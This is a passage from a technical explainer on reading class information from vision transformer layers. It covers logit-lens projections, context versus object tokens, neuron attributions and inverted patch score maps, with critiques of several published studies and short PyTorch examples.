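Removing the context may cause the larger drop partly because it removes more tokens. If the two groups together make up all the image tokens, the overall rate of 60.73% implies that about 29% of tokens show the object, since 0.29 × 71.91 + 0.71 × 56.24 ≈ 60.8. Removing the context would then take away roughly 71% of the input, and removing the object only 29%. Removing equal numbers of tokens at random would test this explanation, but Vilas and colleagues report no such control.

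The 38.68% is the more informative number because, with the object gone, context tokens still rank its class first almost 400 times as often as chance. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the class prototypes contain information about typical surroundings, so open water, for instance, would count as evidence for a boat.

Removing the object can leave traces of it. A 32-pixel patch on the outline contains both object and background, so if such patches count as context, an ear or a hoof may remain in the picture. Shadows and reflections remain too. The remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the gaps form a crude silhouette, although a silhouette on a 7 × 7 grid can't be very informative. Repeating the measurement without the patches next to the outline would show how much of the 38.68% depends on these traces.

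### Why background tokens read as the object

Vilas and colleagues offer two explanations for class readings in context tokens. These tokens may collect class information from object tokens through attention, or the class prototypes may include the context. The removal experiment suggests that both happen. About a third of the context readings disappear when the object tokens are removed, and the other two thirds remain. This split is rough, since removing tokens also disturbs the network in other ways.

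The learned pooling that Ghiasi and colleagues describe is a more specific version of the first explanation, because it places the transfer in the last layer. They say that all tokens then contain roughly identical information. That can't be quite right for ViT-B/32, where object tokens still lead context tokens by almost 16 points after the last block. Pooling in the last layer also can't explain high scores in earlier blocks. But it is a good reason to be careful with last-block rates and to compute rates for the block before it as well.

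In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) propose a third explanation, which they call lazy aggregation. A photograph usually has more background patches than object patches, and the label applies only to the image as a whole. They argue that the easiest way to reduce the loss is to spread the object's information into the background tokens, where [CLS] can collect it.

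Their evidence comes from a different measurement. They score each patch by its cosine similarity to the final [CLS] token, not to a class prototype, and count how often the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the object. This happens in 42.7% of images for a ViT and 68.4% for ResNet, a convolutional network. Limiting how far attention can reach in a small ViT raised the figure from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Using larger patches, which lowers the proportion of background tokens, also raised the figure, from 44% to 52%, and reduced accuracy from 62% to 55%.

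Shi and colleagues also masked patches in the input image. A ViT-B/16 lost no accuracy when they masked more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to [CLS], but its accuracy fell sharply when they masked the least similar ones. So the patches most similar to [CLS] contain little that the classifier needs, and their similarity must come from elsewhere in the image.

This seems to conflict with some of the other results. In a ViT-B/16, Schaffer and colleagues find that object tokens outscore the background on the correct class in 98.4% of images, although some other models show the reverse. Both results can hold because the measurements differ. One compares the single highest patch with [CLS], while the other compares patches with a prototype and averages over all of them. A background token could resemble [CLS] for reasons unrelated to the correct class.

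Lazy aggregation suggests a way to test why object tokens lose accuracy when the context tokens are removed. If the cause is that the network has fewer tokens in which to store information, greying out the context patches should hurt accuracy much less than removing their tokens, because a greyed-out patch still produces a token.

A fourth possibility concerns only a few tokens. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) cites an earlier finding that very large DINOv2 models store information about the whole image in patches that are otherwise redundant. Extra "register" tokens give the network another place to put it. Shi and colleagues doubt that this storage is the root of the problem, because adding registers to their ViT removed the unusually long vectors typical of storage patches, but the top patch was still inside the box in only 41.5% of images.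 Such storage is at most a small part of the explanation for the base-size networks of the 2023 study.

### Before and after fine-tuning on damaged images

Researchers can also use the projection to compare two versions of one network. In a 2026 fine-tuning study, Gao and colleagues did this for the [CLS] token of Google's ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned six versions, three on images with increasing Gaussian blur and three on images with increasing noise, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images for each. They then tested all versions on 1,000 new images.

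On blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original model to 75.3% for the version trained on the strongest blur. In the projection, all versions give the correct class about the same probability in the early layers, but those trained on the strongest damage give it a higher probability in the middle to late layers. The correct class also ranks first at an earlier layer in these versions than in the original.

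The average for that first layer excludes images that a model never classifies correctly, which probably biases the comparison against the finding. A fine-tuned model classifies more images correctly, and the additional ones are likely to be difficult images on which the correct class emerges late. Including them would raise the fine-tuned model's average, yet it was still lower.

Two other problems are more serious. A class can rank first in one layer and lose that place in the next block, so the first layer where it ranks first may not be the layer where it settles. Recording the layer after which the top class stops changing, as *Looking Beyond The Top-1* does, would avoid this.

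The other problem is that Gao and colleagues describe fine-tuning the ViT but do not mention freezing its head. If the head changed too, the two versions are compared using different prototypes, and the correct class could emerge earlier because the prototypes moved towards the middle-layer states, even if the states themselves hardly changed. Projecting both versions' states with the original head, and then both with the fine-tuned head, would settle whether this happened.

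Their other analyses give some reason to take this seriously. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer to break each state down into a small number of active features, then compared the features of clean and blurred images. The similarities between the two sets of features had almost the same distribution in the original model as in the version fine-tuned on the strongest blur. The effects of fine-tuning were also narrow. Training on blur made little or no difference to accuracy on noisy images, and vice versa, and neither changed accuracy on clean images.

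## How to project layer outputs and single neurons

A hidden state is the sum of everything written to it so far, so its projection cannot show which layer supplied the class information. Finding the source requires projecting each layer's output separately. Each output has the same length d as the state, so it can be multiplied by E in the same way. A layer's output can be split further into the contributions of single attention heads and single MLP neurons, which can also be projected.

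### Splitting one logit into layer contributions

This split is known as direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which studies how language models recall facts, describes it as an extension of the logit lens that measures each component's direct effect on the output. For a ViT with a final layer normalization, the full logit formula from the second section becomes

$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} \sum_m (\gamma \odot e_c)\cdot(m - \bar{m}\mathbf{1}) + e_c\cdot\beta + b_c$$

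Here x is the final [CLS] state before normalization, and m runs over the 25 vectors that add up to it in ViT-B. The last two terms are constant.

Subtracting the mean is a linear step, so it can be done on each vector separately, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) does for the five parts of a two-layer network. The standard deviation σ depends on the whole sum. The usual way around this is to measure σ once, on the complete state, and treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that this does not change the result of the computation. In code, continuing the earlier example:

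```python
x = states[11][0, 0]                  # final [CLS] state, before normalization
sigma = (x.var(unbiased=False) + model.norm.eps).sqrt()
w = model.norm.weight * model.head.weight[label]

def contribution(m):                  # m: what one layer added to [CLS]
    return (m - m.mean()) @ w / sigma

constant = model.head.weight[label] @ model.norm.bias + model.head.bias[label]
```

Forward hooks on `block.attn` and `block.mlp` collect the 24 layer outputs, and the input to the first block is the 25th vector. The 25 contributions and the constant should add up to the model's logit, up to rounding. If they don't, the model may use LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's output by learned factors before adding it to the residual stream. In that case, the hooks need to capture the outputs after this scaling.

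The sum of the contributions is exact, but because of normalization, a single layer's contribution only approximates how much the logit would change without that layer. Suppose the last layer adds a vector equal to half the stream it received, making the final state 1.5 times as long. By the formula, this layer contributes a third of the logit (apart from the constant). But without the layer, the state would point in the same direction, normalization would remove the difference in length, and the logit would be the same.

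*READ* (2026) raises this problem for video models that use a selective scan. Over the range of logits observed there, 32–44% of the readout direction has no effect on the logit. Removing this part gives the gradient of the logit at the final state, but a gradient is only accurate for small changes, and layers make large ones. The median block in those models moves the residual stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%. *READ* therefore averages the gradient along the path from the state before a block to the state after it. The percentages for an ImageNet ViT may be quite different.

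*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) separates two effects of changing a component. The direct effect is what the change does at the old scale, σ. The indirect effect comes from the new σ, which changes the contribution of everything else. The indirect effect is less of a problem when comparing classes, because a new σ multiplies the variable part of every logit by the same factor. Apart from the constants, this can't change which of two classes has the higher logit. It's therefore safer to decompose the difference between two logits, such as zebra minus horse, than to interpret the size of one logit.

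### What "direct" leaves out

If block 3 writes a stripe pattern to the residual stream and a neuron in block 9 responds by adding the zebra direction, the projection attributes that direction to block 9. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the resulting bias in scores for early-layer attention heads in language models and uses a variant of the tuned lens to address it.

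The gap is bigger in a [CLS] classifier, because what a layer writes to an image token can contribute to the prediction only after attention carries it to [CLS].

However, that last transfer can be divided by head and by the position that the information came from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this for the direct contribution of each attention layer in a language model. In ViT-B/16, the same division gives 12 blocks × 12 heads × 197 tokens = 28,368 terms for each class, which show how much each patch contributed to [CLS] through each head. A patch's state may already contain information from other patches, so these terms show which position the information entered [CLS] from, not necessarily where it was in the image.

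A layer's small contribution can also be the sum of large ones that mostly cancel. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), ordinary attribution assigns +0.7 logits to a language model's final layer. Features related to verification and checking contribute +3.5 logits in that layer, but other features offset most of this. For an MLP layer in a ViT, the natural next step is to look at its neurons.

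### An MLP neuron as a key and a value

For one token with normalized state x, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \mathrm{GELU}(k_j \cdot x + a_j)\, v_j + b_{out}$$

Each neuron j has a key k_j, a column of the layer's input matrix, and a value vector v_j, a row of its output matrix. The dot product of the token's representation with the key measures how strongly the key's pattern is present in the token. The nonlinear function GELU turns this dot product into the neuron's coefficient, and the layer adds the value vector multiplied by that coefficient to its output. Each MLP layer in ViT-B has 3,072 neurons.

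Geva and colleagues, who call the coefficient a memory coefficient, conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the input and each value a distribution over the words that follow it. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the Transformer, had already compared MLPs to neural memories. Many MLP neurons can be strongly active for the same token, because an MLP doesn't apply the softmax that makes one strong match in a neural memory weaken the others.

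The formula that Vilas and colleagues use has no bias terms, whereas *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes an input bias a_j and an output bias b_out. The input bias shifts the threshold at which a neuron becomes active. The output bias adds the same vector to every token in every image, so its projection should be kept separate from the neurons' contributions.

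A value vector is fixed after training, so computing E·v_j requires no image. In the small network from the second section, with classes cat (2, 0), dog (1, 1), car (0, 2) and boat (−1, 1), a neuron with value vector (1, 0) has projected scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog, 0 for car and −1 for boat, so it promotes animals over vehicles. Suppose the neuron has a coefficient of 1.5 for the token (0.5, 1), for which car originally has the highest logit. The neuron adds 1.5 times its value vector, which changes the token to (2, 1) and gives logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog, 2 for car and −1 for boat. Car drops from first place to third, although its logit is still 2.

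Vilas and colleagues list the top classes for some value vectors in MLP layer 11 of two networks. These are examples:

| Network | Neuron | Classes with the highest projected scores |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | v4 | racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball, croquet ball |
| ViT-B/32 | v8 | arctic fox, brown bear, wombat, American black bear, wild boar |
| ViT-B/32 | v33 | strawberry, pineapple, tray, banana |
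| ViT-B/32 | v40 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |
| ViT-B/16 | v2 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola |
| ViT-B/16 | v21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

Some groups are biological, while others seem to reflect shared scenes. For example, trays are grouped with fruit, which often lies on them, and water buffalo are grouped with gondolas, which also appear in water. There is no obvious reason for the catamaran to be grouped with rodents.

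The lists describe what a neuron adds but not what activates it. Neuron v4 promotes rackets and balls, but its key might detect a tennis court, a white line or a round object. Vilas and colleagues leave interpreting the keys to future work. They expect this to be harder than in language models because a ViT's input and output spaces don't match.

They also found the examples by manual inspection, so the lists don't show how common such neurons are. All the listed neurons have an index of 40 or lower, out of 3,072, which suggests that examples were easy to find. But some of the lists' coherence may come from E itself. If the prototypes for racket and tennis ball point in similar directions, any vector that scores high on one will tend to score high on the other. Projecting random vectors onto the same prototypes would show how much coherence comes from E alone.

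### Why attention layers are harder to read

Vilas and colleagues extend the key-value description to attention. The terms are confusing here, because an attention layer already has keys and values of its own. In the extended description, the "keys" are the columns of the matrices that compute the attention values, and the "value vectors" are the rows of the layer's output matrix. ViT-B has 768 of these pairs per attention layer, 64 for each head. For token i, the coefficient of pair j in head h is

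$$m_{ij} = \sum_t A^h_{it}\,(x_t \cdot w_j)$$

where w_j is the key and A is the attention weight. The coefficient is therefore a weighted average of how well the key matches each token in the image. A zebra patch can cause an update to the token for a patch of grass, which an MLP neuron can't do.

This formula has no GELU, so a coefficient can be strongly negative. When it is, the layer subtracts the value vector, which promotes the classes at the bottom of that vector's list, and the top classes alone describe only half of what the pair does.

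The pairs themselves are also partly arbitrary. Within one head, the network multiplies by the key matrix and then by that head's part of the output matrix, with only a weighted average over tokens in between. Replacing these matrices with

$$W_V^h R \quad \text{and} \quad R^{-1} W_{out}^h$$

for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R leaves the layer's output unchanged (any value bias needs the same factor R). But the 64 keys and 64 value vectors are now different, and so are their top classes. Mixing the neurons of an MLP layer in this way would change its output, because GELU acts on each neuron separately.

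So a single value vector is weaker evidence in an attention layer than in an MLP layer. Neither the output of a complete head nor the 64-dimensional space that its value vectors span depends on R.

### Whether a layer raises the correct class

One of the four main measures Vilas and colleagues use to compare attention and MLP layers is the class similarity change rate, the percentage of tokens for which the correct class has a higher logit in the layer's output than in its input. They found that attention layers score above chance on this measure in at least part of the network, usually by more for [CLS] than for image tokens. In the early and middle blocks, attention raises the correct class in more object tokens than context tokens. MLP layers peak around the penultimate block and otherwise score below chance, except in the GAP network, which averages its image tokens.

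As written, the measure compares the layer's own output with the state that it will be added to. The paper's equations define a layer's output as the vector before the residual addition, which creates this problem:

| Logit in the input | Logit in the layer's output | Logit after the addition | Change rate counts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | a fall | a rise |
| −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 | a rise | a fall |

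A layer can therefore raise the correct class's logit for every token and still have a change rate of zero. This becomes more likely in later blocks, where the stream has already accumulated a high logit and a single layer's output would have to exceed that total. The low rates for most MLP layers could simply mean that their outputs are smaller than the stream.

If the calculation did include the residual, the same low rates would mean that most MLP layers move most tokens away from the correct class, which would be a striking result. The code's README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, doesn't make clear whether the calculation included the residual, so `extractor.py` is again the first place to check. The appendix also reports the change for whole blocks, where there is no such ambiguity because a block's output includes the residual.

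A simpler measure would ask whether the layer's own output has a positive centred logit for the correct class:

$$(e_c - \bar{e}) \cdot o > 0$$

Centring matters here for the same reason as when comparing patches. Shuffling the image labels then gives the chance level, which may not be exactly 50%.

### Whether value vectors resemble prototypes

The class-value agreement score uses only the weights. For each class, Vilas and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the class prototype and every value vector in the layer, and take the highest. A high score means that at least one value vector points towards that class.

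In deeper blocks, both self-attention and MLP layers score significantly higher than in a network with random weights. MLP layers reach higher peaks, which is the basis for the claim that they make stronger categorical updates.

The highest of many random similarities is well above zero. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√768 = 0.036. The expected maximum is about 0.128, or 3.5 standard deviations, over the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer, and about 0.114 over the 768 value vectors of an attention layer. The MLP maximum is 0.014 higher because MLP layers have four times as many vectors. In ViT-L, with 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 neurons per layer, the expected MLP maximum is about 0.113, so raw scores are not quite comparable between network sizes either.

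The network with random weights has the same number of vectors, so it accounts for this baseline, but not for structure in the trained prototypes. If all prototypes share a common component, one value vector that points along it raises the score of all 1,000 classes without distinguishing between them. Centring the prototypes first removes this component. A stricter control would apply one random rotation to all the prototypes, which preserves the angles between them but breaks their relation to the value vectors.

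The arbitrary matrix R is another problem for attention layers. The 64 value vectors of a head span a 64-dimensional space. In a random space of that size, the direction closest to a given prototype has a cosine of about √(64/768) = 0.29 with it. A suitable R would turn that direction into one of the head's value vectors, raising the agreement score for that class from about 0.11 to 0.29 without changing what the network computes. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between MLP and attention layers comes from the coordinates the attention weights happened to end up in after training.

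Even in an MLP layer, the score doesn't show how much a neuron contributes. A neuron that is almost never active can have a perfectly aligned value vector. Scaling value vectors to length one also hides differences in their length.

### What the most active neurons promote

The key-value agreement rate also depends on the image. For each token, Vilas and colleagues take the five keys with the highest coefficients, then list the top five classes of each corresponding value vector. The rate is the percentage of tokens for which these lists include the correct class.

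A token seems to count as a match if any of the five lists of five classes includes the correct class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, five random lists would match for 1 − 0.995⁵ = 2.5% of tokens. With CIFAR-100's 100 classes, this rises to 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%, so the CIFAR-100 network's rates need a separate baseline.

In the earlier blocks, attention layers have higher agreement rates than MLP layers. The MLP rate peaks in the penultimate blocks, and the attention rate peaks in the last blocks, generally at a higher value. Vilas and colleagues conclude that attention layers make weaker class updates than MLP layers, but in more image tokens.

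The five neurons with the highest coefficients may not contribute the most, because a neuron with a slightly lower coefficient can add more if its value vector is longer. In attention layers, the ranking also leaves out pairs with large negative coefficients, which can promote the correct class by subtracting a value vector that points away from it. Ranking pairs by the coefficient times the projected score of the correct class would address both problems, although the choice of R would still affect attention layers.

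The final measure, compositionality, shows whether one of these neurons determines the class that the layer promotes. A layer's prediction counts as composite if its top class is not the top class of any of the five most active value vectors. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to zebra, 2 to horse and 0 to cow, and another adds 0 to zebra, 2 to horse and 3 to cow. The sum is 4 for horse and 3 for each of the others, so horse comes first even though it is not the top class of either neuron.

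In the penultimate MLP layers, between 50% and 70% of predictions match one of the five most active value vectors. The other 30% to 50% are composite, meaning they match none of the five. In the last attention layers, more than 70% are composite, except in the CIFAR-100 network. The high share in attention layers fits the algebra, since nothing in an attention head causes a single value vector to represent a class.

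### Strong MLP updates late, wider attention updates earlier

The 2023 paper suggests that MLP layers make strong class updates shortly before the end of the network, while attention layers make weaker, more widespread updates earlier. Attention layers have higher key-value agreement than MLP layers in earlier blocks, but their agreement still peaks in the last blocks.

Vilas and colleagues also found support for the late MLP peak by checking, for each token, whether the top class of the residual stream matched that of the attention output, the MLP output or the stream before the update. In early blocks, it usually matched none of the three and instead came from their combination. In later blocks, it matched the layer outputs more often. Matches with the attention output peaked in the last block. Matches with the MLP output peaked in block 11 of the 12-block [CLS] networks and close to the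 end in ViT-L/16.

Their explanation is that the MLP layers before the last block are the last from which [CLS] can still collect information through attention. This follows from the training problem described in the first section. The last MLP layer still updates [CLS] itself, so the explanation covers only the image tokens. If it is right, the MLP peak should move to the last block when the measures are computed for [CLS] alone.

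The GAP network fits this account in one respect. Its last MLP layer can affect the prediction through every image token, and the match between the MLP and the stream is highest in that layer. But the network doesn't show the high class-value agreement of the others and makes only limited use of key-value pairs. Vilas and colleagues suggest that its class information is spread over many value vectors. The results are compatible with this, because a layer's total output can point clearly towards a class even if none of its neurons does. One could test the idea by counting how many of the largest contributions are needed to reproduce the layer's top class.

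Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, study the MLP layers of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its final vector with text descriptions of the classes. For each MLP layer, they train a substitute that reconstructs its output from small sets of active features in the same layer and all earlier ones. They can then split a late MLP output by the layers where its component features first appeared, which direct logit attribution doesn't do.

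For image tokens, each layer's output comes mostly from features in that same layer. For [CLS], contributions come from layers throughout the network, and several early layers contribute at least as much as the last one. This is compatible with the late MLP peak in the 2023 paper because Chatzoudis and colleagues measure shares of the whole output vector, most of which may have nothing to do with the class. They also credit the layer where a feature originates rather than the layer that turns it into a class.

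They also tested their scores by removing parts of the reconstructed output of the last MLP layer in a ViT-B/32:

| Dataset | All source layers | Highest-scoring layer removed | Only the top four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 80.54% | 74.94% | 80.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31% | 59.68% | 59.96% |
| COCO | 43.26% | 42.98% | 43.02% |

On ImageNet-100, the highest-scoring source layer clearly matters, since removing it lowers accuracy by 5.6 points, and keeping only the top four layers is enough. On CIFAR-100, keeping only four layers loses almost as much accuracy as removing the best one, and on COCO neither change has much effect. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report the effect of removing a randomly chosen layer, so even the ImageNet-100 drop doesn't show how much better it is to choose layers by score than at random.

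### Agreement on correctly classified images

In every network except GAP, the key-value agreement rate of the penultimate MLP layers is significantly higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. Most of the networks also show this difference, though smaller, in the deeper attention layers. Vilas and colleagues take this to suggest that key-value mechanisms meaningfully affect performance.

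But the difference is a correlation, and the clarity of the photograph could explain it. If a zebra is large, well lit and in full view, neurons that promote "zebra" are more likely to be among the most active, and the classifier is also more likely to be right. This would be true even if the prediction depended entirely on other neurons.

Because the agreement rate is measured against the correct class, it will almost inevitably differ between correctly classified and misclassified images. Suppose the network mistakes an impala for an ibex, and its most active neurons promote "ibex". The agreement rate counts this as a failure because the correct class is "impala", but the neurons may have influenced the prediction just as strongly as in a correctly classified image. Calculating agreement with the predicted class would test this. If that rate is equally high for both groups of images, the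 key-value mechanism works the same way in both, and the difference lies in which class it promotes.

Matching the two groups on object size and classifier confidence would remove some of the influence of easy images. Testing whether the neurons contribute to the prediction requires changing their coefficients and measuring the output, though later layers may compensate for the change.

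## Mapping class scores over the image, and why some maps come out inverted

The measures in the earlier sections mostly pool tokens from many images and ignore each token's position. But an image token keeps its place in the grid through every block, so its projected score can be plotted on the photograph at the position of its patch. Plotting one class's score for every image token gives a patch score map. In most ImageNet classifiers, the object stands out on this map. In some others, and in every CLIP-type model that Schaffer and colleagues tested, the background usually scores higher than the object, so a high score doesn't always mark where the network finds the object.

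### Drawing the map

For ViT-B/16, the map consists of 196 logits for one class, arranged in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarged to the size of the photograph. Given the list `states` from the earlier code and a binary `mask` that outlines the object in the same 224 × 224 crop:

```python
z = model.norm(states[10])                       # block 11, all 197 tokens
grid = model.head(z)[0, 1:, label].reshape(14, 14)

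share = torch.nn.functional.avg_pool2d(mask[None, None].float(), 16)[0, 0]
on_object = share > 0.5                          # more than half the patch is object
gap = grid[on_object].mean() - grid[~on_object].mean()
```

The first two lines make the map. The rest compute how much higher the average score is on the object than on the background. The measurements below are based on this difference.

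Many plotting functions stretch the colour scale from each map's lowest score to its highest, so a map with scores from 2.30 to 2.31 looks as vivid as one with scores from 0 to 10. Using a fixed scale for all blocks and images avoids this. Alternatively, printing the range next to each map lets readers see the difference.

The map also depends on the choice of class. A map of the correct class can highlight the object perfectly even when the network misclassifies the image, because the wrong class may have scored higher. The alternative is to label each patch with its highest-scoring class, but this doesn't show how much higher that class scored than the others.

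### Maps that resemble segmentations

In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), a post written in collaboration with Neel Nanda, Joseph used Prisma, an open-source library for studying vision models, to show each patch's top ImageNet class as an emoji. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the top class at the last layer is cat for the cat patches and toilet for the toilet patches, so the map looks much like a segmentation. Joseph notes that this result is not obvious, since the model is trained to predict only one class per image, from the [CLS] token.

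Maps from successive layers show the label changing. Shortly before the end of the network, the patches covering the cat already decode to an animal, but incorrectly to "dog". One block later, they decode to "cat".

The cat and the toilet are a favourable case because ImageNet has a class for each. In the 2023 study, the object's class ranked first for 56% of the context tokens in the last block of ViT-B/32. The map for a photograph of a cat against a bare wall might therefore show "cat" over much of the wall, since no other class fits the wall better.

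In another of Joseph's images, the patches on a group of children decode to "abaya", a type of robe. Joseph suggests that the children's ethnicity may have played a part, and treats the label as one consequence of having only 1,000 classes to cover every concept. ImageNet has no class for children, so these patches cannot get the right label. In a different image, the centre of a green apple decodes to "bagel". ImageNet does have a class for green apples ("Granny Smith"), so a missing class does not explain this error.

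Joseph presents these maps as preliminary results on a handful of images, without measuring how often they match the objects.

### How often the object outscores the background

Schaffer and colleagues measured this for dozens of models. For each image they average the correct class's score over the object's tokens and over all the others:

$$S_{obj} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} s_j, \qquad S_{bg} = \frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{j \notin M} s_j$$

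M is the set of tokens with more than half their pixels inside the object's outline. A is the share of images in which the object's score, S_obj, is higher than the background's, S_bg. A model counts as aligned if A is at least two thirds, inverted if A is below one third, and unexplainable in between.

They use the second-to-last layer for models whose head takes only the [CLS] token, and the last layer for DINOv2.

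The images come from PartImageNet++, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined object parts. The table shows selected results. DeiT is a family of ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, and SAM is the sharpness-aware minimization from the second section.

| Model | Accuracy | A, second-to-last layer | A, last layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% | aligned |
| ViT-S/16, trained on ImageNet only | 89.7% | 98.4% | 98.3% | aligned |
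| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6% | 92.2% | 95.1% | aligned |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 82.2% | 70.5% | 70.5% | aligned |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 92.6% | – | 63.5% | unexplainable |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 92.4% | 6.4% | 11.2% | inverted |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% | inverted |
| CLIP-B/16 | – | 2.0% | 14.3% | inverted |

Of the 25 classifiers in the full comparison, 19 are aligned, two are unexplainable and four are inverted. The inverted classifiers still classify reasonably well. One of them, ViT-B/16 trained with SAM, is slightly more accurate on these images than the standard ViT-B/16.

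(The accuracies are high for ImageNet models. DINOv2-B/14, for instance, gets 92.1% here but 84.3% on the ImageNet validation set. The photographs may be easier, or some of them may have been in the training data, so A could be somewhat different on unseen images.)

ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S/16 have the same architecture, were both trained only on ImageNet, and have accuracies within a point of each other, yet A is 98.4% for ViT-S/16 and 1.4% for DeiT-S/16. The difference must come from the training recipe or from chance. Size can matter too, since DeiT-B is aligned while the two smaller DeiTs are inverted. Both ViTs trained with SAM are inverted, so the optimizer plausibly has an effect, but two training runs are not much evidence.

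An inverted map still locates the object. If the background scores higher than the object in 98% of images, swapping the colours gives a map on which the object scores higher in 98%. The map misleads only someone who doesn't know it is inverted. An A near 50% is worse, because swapping the colours on every map would still leave about half of them inverted.

A model can have a middling A even when its maps are informative for some classes. The 63.5% in the table for DINOv2-L/14 is an average over groups of classes that behave differently. In the last layer, images of animals are unexplainable as a group while the other images are aligned, so a map from this model is more trustworthy for a teapot than for a zebra. One layer earlier, the animals are inverted and the rest are unexplainable.

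### Where the two studies agree

The 2023 study's main networks belong to the aligned group. A is 98.4% for ViT-B/16, 97.5% for ViT-B/32, 97.8% for ViT-L/16 and 98.6% for the MIIL version of ViT-B/16. The model names match across the two studies, though the exact weights may not. Vilas and colleagues also found stronger alignment in object tokens, so the two studies agree on these networks. However, Schaffer and colleagues cite the 2023 paper among those that assume intermediate states consistently map to interpretable concepts, and show that this assumption can fail in networks with the same architecture.

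The studies also measure different things. The identifiability score compares classes within one token, while A compares tokens for one class, and the two can disagree:

| | Zebra | Horse | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token on the zebra | −4 | −9 | −8 |
| Token on the background | −2 | −5 | −1 |

The token on the zebra ranks "zebra" first and the background token does not, so the object is easier to identify by rank. The zebra map is still inverted, because the background token's score of −2 is higher than the zebra token's −4. An inverted classifier could therefore still have a high identifiability rate on its object tokens. Whether this happens is an open question, because Schaffer and colleagues don't report ranks and the 2023 study included neither DeiTs nor networks trained with SAM.

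### Vector length and registers

As described in the second section, cosine similarities rule out vector length as the cause of inversion in ViT-B/16 trained with SAM, but without centring, a component common to all prototypes could still contribute. The evidence against length is even clearer for DeiT-S. Its mean logit is −4.73 on the object and −0.57 on the background, but its object tokens are only 7% longer than its background tokens. Lengthening a background token by 7% would change its logit only from −0.57 to about −0.61. Switching to cosine similarity changes A only from 1.4% to 1.3%.

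Another suspect was the storage of whole-image information in background patches, which registers are meant to prevent. If this caused inversion, models without registers should be inverted and models with them aligned. The DINOv2 models come in both versions:

| DINOv2 size | A without registers | A with registers |
|---|---|---|
| S/14 | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| B/14 | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| L/14 | 63.5% | 41.1% |
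| g/14 | 75.6% | 96.8% |

Registers don't move any of these models into a different group, and Schaffer and colleagues conclude that inversion is unrelated to registers. That conclusion is fair for the groups, but A falls by 22 points in the L model and rises by 21 in the g model, so registers, or differences between training runs, do affect how reliable the maps are.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, offer a possible explanation for the deteriorating maps in DINOv2-L. They restricted the final attention layer so that [CLS] could attend only to image tokens or only to registers, then compared each output with the normal one. In the small and base models, the image tokens alone almost reproduce the normal output. In the large and giant models they do not, and in the giant model the registers alone come closer. Maps would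 plausibly deteriorate when [CLS] relies less on the image tokens.

This explanation doesn't fit the giant model, whose A is 96.8% with registers. A is still 96.5% with a new head trained on the [CLS] token alone, so the high value isn't due to the mean image token in the official head. A network whose last attention layer draws mainly on other tokens can evidently still produce an almost perfectly aligned map. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar mismatch from interventions on ViTs that count objects, where final-layer object tokens allow accurate decoding but have no functional role.

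### CLIP and its relatives

CLIP learns from image-caption pairs and has no fixed list of classes, so the text vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra" serves as the class prototype. To draw a map, Schaffer and colleagues apply CLIP's final normalization and projection to each image token, then compute the cosine similarity between the result and that text vector.

All the tested models of this kind produce inverted maps. A is 2.0% for CLIP-B/16, 4.3% for CLIP-L/14, and between 1.5% and 4.6% for five sizes of MetaCLIP. As in the classifiers, the pattern develops with depth. Early layers show no clear difference between object and background, and the inversion grows in later layers.

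They first suspected the loss, which compares every image with all the captions in a batch through one softmax. SigLIP instead classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. Since the original SigLIP has no [CLS] token, they trained their own version with one, a ViT-B/32, on about 400 million image-caption pairs. Its A of 22.5% still indicates inversion but is clearly higher than the 5.7% of a softmax model with the same architecture and dataset and about the same amount of training. There is only one SigLIP run, and other training settings may also differ, so it is hard to say whether the loss weakens the inversion.

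More training does not remove the inversion. Across 29 models with different sizes, datasets and training lengths, A ranges from 2.0% to 13.8%. Schaffer and colleagues see a trend towards stronger inversion with more data and longer training. The trend is clear for B/16, where A falls from 13.8% with the least data and training to 2.2% with the most. It is much less clear for L/14, where A on the smallest dataset drops from 12.1% to 2.5% and then rises to 7.0% as training gets longer.

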